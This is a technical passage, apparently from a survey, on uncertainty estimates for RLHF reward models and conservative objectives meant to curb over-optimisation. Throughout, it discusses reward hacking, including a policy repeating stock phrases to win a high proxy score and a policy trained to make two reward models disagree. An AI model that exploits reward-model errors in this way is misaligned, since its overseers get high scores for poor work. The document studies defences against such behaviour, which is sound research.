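Adding the separate uncertainties never underestimates the uncertainty of the difference, but here it makes a well-supported preference look like a guess. *RewardUQ* adds them this way to build its bounds on preference probabilities. Treating the errors as independent can either overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty of the difference. For example, if A is at (0, 1) and B is at (0, −1), each score has an uncertainty of 1, and the independent formula gives 1.4 for the difference, but the correct value is 2.

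Cases like the first example are probably common, because information about the prompt that both embeddings share, such as its topic or language, cancels in z⁺ − z⁻. The preference pairs therefore never reduce the uncertainty along the directions that encode this information, and u(z) for a single response may reflect the prompt more than the quality of the answer. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the constant C(x) free for the same reason.

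### What a fixed embedding can hide

The formula uses only z, not the text itself. Suppose every training pair contains short answers and the policy starts to write padded essays. If the network gives an essay the embedding (1, 0), close to that of a good short answer, the formula assigns it an uncertainty of 0.1, however much the essay differs from the training data. The method can detect that difference only if the embedding preserves it. Training a network to predict preferences does little to make it preserve differences that never affected a label in its training data.

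Another weakness is that the reward head is linear. Suppose the first axis represents length and has a learned weight of 0.5. A response at (1, 0) has a reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At (10, 0), both are ten times larger, so the reward minus one standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 4. The standard deviation reflects uncertainty about the slope, but not the possibility that longer answers stop being better. An ensemble has the same problem if all its members learned the same tendency.

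### Laplace approximation on adapters

The same approximation also works beyond the last layer. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to low-rank adapters. The method, Laplace-LoRA, runs after ordinary fine-tuning and leaves the trained weights unchanged.

For each response, Laplace-LoRA computes the gradient g, which measures how the score would change if each adapter weight changed slightly. The variance of the score is gᵀ Σ g, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the approximate posterior. With a linear head and no adapters, g is the embedding z, and the formula reduces to the one for the last layer. The adapters in the 2023 paper had about 6 million weights, so a full Σ would have about 36 trillion entries. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes, Laplace-LoRA uses a Kronecker-factored approximation of the curvature, which represents each layer's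 large matrix by two small ones.

Because g depends on activations throughout the network, this estimate may pick up unusual features of a response that are missing from the last embedding. But it takes more compute, since each score needs a gradient, and it still covers only small changes around the trained weights.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) tested Laplace-LoRA on a proxy reward model of 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When the proxy alone selected the best of n responses, the gold reward of the selected responses fell at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the proxy reward reduced this over-optimisation. The amount subtracted grew with n, as expected if selection favours unfamiliar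 responses.

The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but the reported results cover only best-of-n. In one best-of-n example with a plain proxy, a policy asked for a company that gives back to the community kept repeating phrases such as "ensure integrity and quality". The response received a proxy reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9.

Yang and colleagues got the best results by combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble. Their formula for the combined variance divides the sum of the members' variances by the square of the number of members. Five members with a variance of 1 each give 0.2, however far apart their scores are. The formula treats the members' errors as independent and ignores their disagreement, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

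*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as unknown and infers a posterior distribution over it from a few demonstrations of the preferences it should follow, which are supplied when the model is used.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally turned off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, scores each response several times with different random masks, and takes the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty estimate.

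*RewardUQ* includes a version for policies trained by DPO, where the reward is implicit in how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. The dropout layer sits just before the final layer, so the rest of the network needs to run only once for each response.

For a dropout layer in front of a linear reward head, the spread has an exact formula. If dropout removes each entry with probability q and scales up the remaining entries to compensate, the standard deviation of the score is

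√(q / (1 − q) × sum of (θᵢzᵢ)²)

With q = 0.1, a response that scores 1 from 100 entries contributing 0.01 each has a standard deviation of 0.03, while a response that gets the same score from a single entry has a standard deviation of 0.33. The standard deviation therefore measures how concentrated the score is across entries. The number of training pairs does not appear in the formula, so doubling the data leaves the uncertainty unchanged unless it also changes the weights or activations. As a result, the estimate can be high for a score that rests on one well-tested feature and low for a score that rests on a hundred untested ones.

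Dropout placed earlier in the network has less predictable effects. The resulting spread in reward scores can still be useful in practice, but there is less reason to interpret it as epistemic uncertainty than there is with a Bayesian last layer.

### Heads that output a mean and a variance

Where people have given responses numerical ratings, a reward model can learn how much those ratings vary. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, attached a head to Llama 3 models that outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. One way to train it is by maximum likelihood, which for a rating R minimises

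(R − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ

If similar responses receive ratings of 3 and 5 equally often, the best values are μ = 4 and σ = 1. A smaller σ would make the first term too large, and a larger σ would increase the second. The trained σ therefore reflects disagreement and noise in the ratings, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

Lou and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, the squared distance between the rating and a random score drawn from the head's bell curve. On average this distance is (R − μ)² + σ², so training pushes σ towards zero for every response. In their runs it fell to about 0.01. The two versions did best on different tests. Starting from a Skywork reward model, squared error scored 92.9 on RewardBench, maximum likelihood 91.7, and an ordinary head without a variance 92.0. Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version to study uncertainty, so the model with the informative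 σ was not the most accurate one on RewardBench.

The likelihood loss doesn't determine what σ should be on text unlike the training data. Lou and colleagues report that σ rises on such text, but their evidence is weak. The unfamiliar examples they list are three multiplications, such as 233 × 6,124, each with the correct answer. They compared these with three conversations from the training set, apparently chosen because their ratings were consistent. A model that had learned only where raters agree would give such conversations a low σ anyway. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between the rewards given by an ensemble of three such models.

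### Quantile heads

A bell curve cannot represent a split in opinion. If half the raters give a poem 1 and the other half give it 5, maximum likelihood gives μ = 3 and σ = 2, so the most likely rating under the model is 3, which nobody gave.

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains the reward model to estimate quantiles instead. The quantile at level τ is the value below which a share τ of the ratings fall. Training uses the pinball loss, which multiplies the size of the error by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, an estimate one point too low is penalized nine times as much as an estimate one point too high, so the best estimate has 90% of the ratings below it. For the poem, the quantiles at 10% and 40% would both be 1, and those at 60% and 90% would both be 5, which shows the two groups.

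Dorka reports that the paper's reward model was more accurate on RewardBench than comparable models that output a single score. Policies trained to avoid risk using the model's estimates also produced fewer extremely negative responses.

Few responses receive enough ratings to estimate a distribution, so the head has to learn from many responses with similar embeddings. The same estimate can then arise either because raters disagree about each response, or because they agree that half of the responses are good and half bad but the network cannot distinguish them. A better network would remove the spread only in the second case.

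### Distributions learned from pairs

Most preference data contain comparisons instead of ratings. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives each response a bell curve of possible rewards and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both curves. If the rewards are independent, their difference has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². A standard approximation of the resulting probability is

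P(first preferred) ≈ σ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(σ₁² + σ₂²)/8))

where σ without a subscript is the sigmoid. With both variances at zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general distributional model.

Suppose the mean rewards of two responses differ by 2. The predicted preference for the response with the higher mean is 88% if the rewards have no spread, and 73% if each has a standard deviation of 2. Two rewards with no spread and a difference of 0.98 also give 73%, so one kind of comparison is not enough to tell a wide spread from a small difference in means.

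Comparisons with other responses can reveal the spread. Against a response 4 points weaker, the model with a wide spread predicts an 88% win rate, while a model with no spread would predict 98%. But each response in a typical dataset appears in only one pair, so the network has to estimate the spread from other responses that it represents similarly.

Maximum likelihood lowers the spread where the model ranks training pairs correctly and raises it where the model gets them wrong, so the spread mainly reflects noisy labels and pairs that are hard for the model to rank. As with the mean-variance head, no term in the loss makes the spread grow on unfamiliar text.

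Adding the two variances also reintroduces the assumption that the two scores are independent. If some raters like long poems and others don't, their scores for two equally long poems will tend to rise and fall together, and most of that disagreement should cancel when the poems are compared.

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the bell curve with a small network that takes the embedding and a possible reward as input and outputs a number that determines how likely that reward is. The resulting distribution can have several peaks, but the method does not add information about responses that the training data do not cover.

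### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction adds an interval with a coverage guarantee to an existing estimate. In its simplest form, a developer sets aside responses with known ratings, runs the reward model on them and sorts the absolute errors. With 99 such responses and a coverage target of 90%, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If that error is 0.8, the interval for every new response is its score plus or minus 0.8.

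The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new response and the 99 old ones were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, and in 90 of them it is within the margin. The guarantee holds even for a poor reward model, though the intervals are wider. The method requires ratings, because a preference pair contains no true reward to compare the score with.

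A fixed margin is the same for every response, so it can't rank responses by uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, therefore start from a quantile head, which divides the possible ratings into intervals that should be equally probable. For any given number of intervals, they take the narrowest block of that many neighbouring intervals. They find the smallest number whose block contains the true rating for each held-out response, then use the number that is enough for 90% of those responses. With 20 intervals and perfect quantiles, that number would be 18. If the quantiles are too close together, the number rises to compensate. The resulting range is wider for responses whose quantiles are further apart.

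To test the estimates, they measured each method's squared error on the half of the test responses to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Test-time dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Earlier conformal method with quantiles | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
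| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Every method beats random selection. Dropout performs about as well as the ensemble on one dataset, better on another and much worse on the third. The methods also differ in how well they predict ratings, so the errors depend on more than the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

The 90% guarantee is also an average across responses. If four-fifths of responses are easy and their intervals always contain the true rating, the intervals for the hard fifth can miss it half the time without violating the guarantee. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger version for individual responses, but it holds only in the limit of a large held-out set and if the quantile estimates approach the true quantiles.

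Optimising a policy breaks exchangeability, because the new responses no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Selecting responses by their proxy score can break it even without any training. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both with variance 1. An interval of 1.64 either side of the proxy contains the gold reward for 90% of ordinary responses. For the response with the highest proxy score out of 64, the noise averages about 1.7, and the same interval contains the gold reward only about half the time. A reward model that shrank its extreme scores by the right amount would avoid this drop in coverage, but the policy can still learn to produce text on which the model makes new kinds of errors.

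Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during training may make their intervals less reliable. Weighted conformal prediction, one of the methods they compared, corrects for a known shift by giving more weight to held-out examples that are typical of the new distribution, but it needs enough of them. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the optimised policy is about 22,000 times more probable under that policy than under the reference policy, so an ordinary held-out set will contain very few like it.

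### Judges that write out a verdict

A language-model judge has no reward head, but its output probabilities can measure its confidence. If the judge must answer "A" or "B" and gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, its confidence in A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 67%.

The verdict token's probability works as an uncertainty estimate when the judge gives its verdict first. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the verdict token has a probability close to 1 whichever response it favours. Uncertainty can then be estimated by generating several judgements and counting the verdicts. If 12 out of 16 favour A, the estimated probability of a verdict for A is 75%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. For a judge that gives only a verdict, sampling just approximates the token probability and takes more compute than reading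 it directly.

The order of the responses matters for both measures. If a judge always picks the first response, its repeated judgments agree completely whichever order is used. Only swapping the responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, shows that the judge has no real preference between them.

Neither measure reveals a mistake that the judge makes every time, since all the verdicts come from the same weights. A second judge can expose some of these mistakes, and Malik and colleagues used two judges this way for the factuality part of RewardBench 2. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because the policy can learn to write wrong solutions that the judge accepts with high confidence, as happened in Rentschler and Roberts's maths experiment.

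*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for reasoning problems that generate several solutions and weight each one's vote by its confidence, often the average probability of its tokens. Two solutions that share an answer and have a confidence of 0.4 each then lose to one with 0.9. The survey also cites a 2025 finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that confidence measures with good overall calibration often fail to separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

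A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which verdicts to check. Similarly, best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt, so a confidence measure that varies only from prompt to prompt cannot affect the choice. These studies concern solutions, not verdicts on other models' answers, so it is uncertain how well the finding carries over to judges.

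Hahami and colleagues point out that preference data usually reduce a 51% preference and a 99% preference to the same label, which harms calibration. They suggest asking AI judges for a confidence score and training the reward model on it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04 and a 99% preference to one of 4.6, whereas training on a plain label pushes both differences up without limit. A reward model trained on confidence scores would also learn any overconfidence in them.

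## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

A good uncertainty estimate is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies. If a reward model gives one response in each of 100 pairs a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response in about 70 of the pairs. A good estimate also discriminates, meaning it is higher where the reward model is more likely to be wrong.

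An uncertainty estimate can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a reward model gives every pair a 50% probability that the first response is better. If researchers count each pair in both orders, the first response is better exactly half the time, so the calibration is perfect, but the estimate can't help identify mistakes. Doubling every uncertainty ruins good calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged.

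To limit over-optimisation, an uncertainty estimate needs both properties on the responses that an optimised policy produces. Most tests use fixed datasets, so they cannot check this.

### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. Each member had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

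The ensemble's combined probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. The disagreement among its members was much less useful. Gleave and Irving used it to choose 4,096 comparisons to label from a pool of about 93,000, each time drawing 16 at random and taking the one the members disagreed on most. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

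That failure could have had another cause, such as all the comparisons being about equally informative, so they also tested the disagreement directly. A human label records one person's choice and doesn't reveal the true probability of a preference. They therefore trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from them. For each pair, they compared two quantities:

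- the error, measured as the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities;
- the disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

The rank correlation between them was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. Gleave and Irving describe this as weak, since it explains only 13% of the variance.

This is probably too harsh, because even a perfect estimate would have a correlation well below 1. The estimate gives the likely size of an error, but the actual error can be small even when the likely size is large. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for half the pairs and 2 for the other half, and the estimate identifies the two halves exactly. Its rank correlation with the size of the errors is only about 0.35. The best possible value in Gleave and Irving's experiment depends on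 how much the true uncertainty varied between pairs, which they did not measure. The failure to improve on random labelling is clearer evidence that the disagreement had little practical value.

They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models from separate pretraining runs were better at exposing each other's mistakes, which fits this explanation.

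### Four outcomes for each pair

*RewardUQ* compares several methods under one set of measures. Each method supplies a reward r and an uncertainty u for a response, which give the confidence interval

r − βu to r + βu

where β is a chosen multiple. A prediction about a pair is confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. It is true if the reward model ranks the pair correctly and false otherwise, so there are four possible outcomes.

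The intervals also give a range for the preference probability. The lower end is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the favoured response's lowest plausible reward and the other response's highest. A prediction is confident exactly when this lower end is above 50%. The table shows results for an invented reward model tested on 100 pairs.

| Pairs | Predicted preference for the favoured response | Range | Pairs ranked correctly | Outcomes |
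|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 93% to 99.4% | 54 (90%) | 54 confident-true, 6 confident-false |
| 40 | 60% | 45% to 73% | 26 (65%) | 26 unconfident-true, 14 unconfident-false |

Some of the unconfident-true predictions may be well supported by the training data. The range adds the two responses' uncertainties, which can exaggerate the uncertainty of the difference between the responses.

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by group size. Here it is

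0.6 × |0.98 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.068

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) penalises a range only when the observed frequency falls outside it. In the first row, the lower end is 93% but the observed frequency is 90%, an error of 3 percentage points. The second row has no error. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, and the lower end is too high in 60 of the 200 ordered pairs, so the EBCE is 60/200 × 0.03 = 0.009. Counting upper ends instead gives the same figure.

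A method could reduce its EBCE to zero by making every range run from 0% to 100%. The framework therefore also has a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. With α = 0, the score is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident, so accuracy has no direct effect. With α = 1, the score is CT − CF divided by the number of pairs. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

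The next table compares the example with three other invented reward models. One makes more confident predictions at the same accuracy, and two always have zero uncertainty.

| | Example | More confident | No uncertainty, 80% accurate | No uncertainty, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident-true | 54 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Confident-false | 6 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Unconfident-true | 26 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
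| Unconfident-false | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, α = 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score, α = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Score, α = 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.2, a reward model that gives no information about its own uncertainty scores highest, simply because it is more accurate. A better ranking score therefore shows better uncertainty estimates only if the reward models have similar accuracy.

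### What the comparison found

*RewardUQ* covers four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks on a policy trained by DPO, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers built them on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To save compute, the researchers used the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

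The researchers trained on UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), Skywork's preference data (77,000) and the data for Tulu 3 8B (273,000). For each method, they used UltraFeedback to choose the settings with the highest ranking score among those with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01. They ran the final tests on the first RewardBench.

Head ensembles and the Bayesian head scored much better when built on Skywork models than on plain Qwen3, where they did worse than adapters and dropout. This makes sense because both methods depend on the embeddings of a frozen network, whereas the other two can adapt the network itself. Part of the improvement is higher accuracy, which the ranking score rewards along with good uncertainty estimates. Malik and colleagues warn that reward models may already have trained on RewardBench's prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

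The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. This ranking also depends on β, which sets the width of the intervals, because fewer predictions count as confident when the intervals are wider. β was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The rate of confident-false predictions still fell with size, but more slowly than the rate of confident-true ones rose. Overconfidence here presumably means that a larger share of the remaining mistakes were confident. The calibration plots show a different problem in smaller models, whose predictions clustered around 50% and were slightly overconfident when further from it.

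The methods differed little in calibration. ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, though in some settings the head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on UltraFeedback or other data.

The researchers deliberately did not optimise a policy against any of these reward models, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of that later training. None of the responses in RewardBench came from a policy trained to exploit the reward models under test, so the results apply to fairly ordinary text.

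### Error among the least uncertain responses

Pan and colleagues tested discrimination by measuring error on the least uncertain half of the responses. This test does not need β, because it depends only on the order of the uncertainties.

A low error on the least uncertain half can be misleading if the ratings in that half are similar, because similar ratings are easy to predict. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's least uncertain half had 68% less squared error than a random half. But R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. These figures imply that the true ratings varied 62% less in the ensemble's half than in the random half, which accounts for most of the drop in error. Pan and colleagues' own method did better, with an R² of 0.794.

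Their abstract also claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments cover only fixed datasets.

### Tests on a policy's own responses

Direct tests on responses from a trained policy are rare. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement between two reward models could identify bad responses. The two models had 8 billion parameters each and differed only in their random seeds, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. On responses from the policy before optimisation, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for finding bad responses.

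They then trained a policy to write responses that the first reward model scored above average and the second scored low. On these responses, the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that high disagreement is a useful warning, while small differences in disagreement between ordinary responses are mostly noise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly states that an uncertainty penalty for best-of-n should be small on typical responses and large on atypical ones.

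The −0.70 comes from a favourable case, because the policy was trained to produce responses on which the two reward models disagree. A policy trained in the usual way is trained to get high reward, and may produce responses that both models mistakenly score highly, so the models would agree. The measure of disagreement also appears to be the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's. The first model's scores were similar in both sets of responses, so high disagreement mostly meant a low score from the second model.

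Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during reinforcement learning, which they say nobody had done before. Their reward is the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct, as estimated by a 27-billion-parameter model with a specially trained output head. They corrected these probabilities with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then kept the correction fixed while training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. For comparison, they trained another policy using the token probabilities of an ordinary judge, built on the same base model, as the reward.

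The table covers the 25,600 answers that each policy wrote while training on the main problem set. It also covers a further run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| | Their model, main set | Ordinary judge, main set | Their model, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
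| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.11 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Average probability minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 | +0.11 |

On the main set, the model was slightly underconfident throughout training. On the hard problems it became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. It still ranked those answers fairly well.

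A change in the share of correct answers alone can cause this. Suppose a score is three times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, 75% of the answers with that score are correct. If only 17% of all answers are correct, the figure falls to 38%. A correction fitted to one mixture of answers is therefore wrong for the other. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they did not test refitting in training.

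Changing the subject matter can have a similar effect. When the researchers applied corrections fitted on maths to four other domains, the ordinary judge's calibration got worse in all four. On instruction following, for example, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.199 to 0.300. The researchers' own model became better calibrated in all four domains, but it remained overconfident about code.

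This study is limited evidence about over-optimisation, mainly because both policies kept improving, so the experiment never reached the stage at which reward rises while true quality falls. The company that built the model also ran the study, with only one training run for each reward. The labels measure mathematical correctness rather than human preferences, and the two ECE figures for the main set come from different policies' answers.

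Other studies test uncertainty estimates indirectly, by checking whether they help to select better responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) used the lower end of a confidence interval as the reward in best-of-n, and in most cases this selected responses with a higher gold reward. This gain does not show that the intervals are calibrated. If the uncertainty rises with length and the reward model overrates long answers, subtracting the uncertainty from the reward will improve selection even if the intervals are far too narrow.

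Success in best-of-n may also fail to carry over to reinforcement learning. Three of the reward models compared in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) performed similarly in best-of-n: a standard Bradley-Terry model, a variant of it and one that outputs a bell curve of rewards. But under PPO, the variant and the bell-curve model quickly led to reward hacking.

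## Conservative objectives that lower the reward where it is uncertain

An uncertainty estimate can limit over-optimisation only if it affects what the policy learns. Conservative objectives lower the reward where the evidence for it is weak, so the policy gains less from exploiting the reward model's errors. The simplest correct each response's score separately. Others correct the policy's average reward, the value of individual tokens or the model itself.

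### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores of an ensemble's members into one reward:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with five ensemble members and λ = 0.5.

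| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 from all five | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks A above B, while the other two rules rank B above A because one member gives A a very low score. If C is a bad response that all five members overrate, it still wins under every rule because the members agree about it.

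A single ensemble member that greatly overrates a response can raise the mean score, so the mean is not a conservative rule. Using the lowest score avoids this problem as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. This rule needs no tuning, but it ignores every other score.

The variance rule uses all the scores, but it penalises disagreement in either direction. If one member's score for B rose from 1.5 to 5.5 and the others stayed the same, B's reward would fall from 1.5 to 1.02. This helps if the policy has found an error in that member, but hurts if the answer is good and only that member scores it correctly. The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

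### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An imagined adversary can replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

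effective reward = minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and divide by Z = E[e^(−r/β)], the average of that factor under p, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of Q/p is then −r/β − log Z. Averaging this under Q and multiplying by β gives the adversary's cost, which is minus the average reward under Q, minus β log Z. Adding the average reward back leaves

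effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

For response A with β = 1, the average of e^(−r) is 0.583, and its negative logarithm is 0.54. The adversary raises the probability of the score of −1 from 20% to 93%.

A large β heavily penalizes any change to p, so the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty almost disappears, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The table compares the exact formula with this Gaussian version for response A.

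| β | Exact effective reward | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 0.25, the Gaussian version puts the reward far below −1, the lowest score from any member. The exact formula can never go below that score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because at small β a single low score dominates the exact formula. Their version divides the squared distances by one less than the number of members, which would lower A's reward further, to −4.20. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

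The paper is purely theoretical. It shows that uncertainty alone does not justify lowering the reward. Hahami and colleagues derive the opposite formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument without an adversary. This formula raises the reward of uncertain responses, and at β = 1 it gives A a reward of 2.78. The case for the cautious version is that optimisation favours responses whose reward is overestimated, much as an adversary would.

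For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which makes λ = 1/(2β) a default that needs no tuning. This default looks far too strong in practice. Coste and colleagues combined a KL penalty of 0.01 with λ = 0.1 in PPO, whereas the default would set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may make up for badly calibrated variances, but a 500-fold difference seems too large to explain that way. They allow the two values of β to differ, and developers have good reason to tune them separately.

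### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation in RLHF. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, used the same training data and differed only in the random seed. The reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled the preference pairs. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels.

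In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). The minimum and the variance rule showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but the mean did over-optimise with noisy labels. These percentages compare the gold reward at the largest n, so they include losses that a developer using a single reward model could have avoided by choosing a smaller n.

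In PPO, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of quality, while a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger. When the labels were noisy, the mean did best with a penalty of 0.1.

The penalty in the variance rule seems to help by keeping the policy among responses on which the ensemble members agree. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy optimised the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when it optimised the variance rule. An ensemble of four members did about as well as one of five and noticeably better than one of three. The gains persisted with larger reward models and more data.

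Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, mainly because their ensembles were trained on human preferences and the members shared errors that no aggregation rule removed. Human labels, unlike randomly flipped ones, favour particular kinds of response, so all the members can come to overrate responses like C. Coste and colleagues also trained for a fixed 3,000 PPO steps, so it is unclear whether the combination that worked for them would still work with much longer training.

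### One worst case for the whole policy

Penalising each response separately assumes a different worst case for every response. Suppose two responses have embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the reward head's weight on the second axis could be wrong by one unit in either direction. Each score is then uncertain by one point, so a separate penalty lowers both rewards by 1. But if the weight is too high, the first score is too high and the second is too low by the same amount, so the average of the two rewards is not uncertain.

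Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore look for a single worst case. Their method, AdvPO, considers all reward heads close enough to the trained one to be plausible given the preference data. It trains the policy against the head that gives the policy the smallest average advantage over a set of reference responses, such as human-written summaries. The worst head has an exact solution, which lowers the policy's average reward by

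b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, and b sets how far a plausible head may be from the trained one. The matrix M summarises the training embeddings, much like H in a Bayesian last layer. If the policy's responses have the same average embedding as the reference responses, the penalty is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that this objective is less pessimistic than penalising every response separately.

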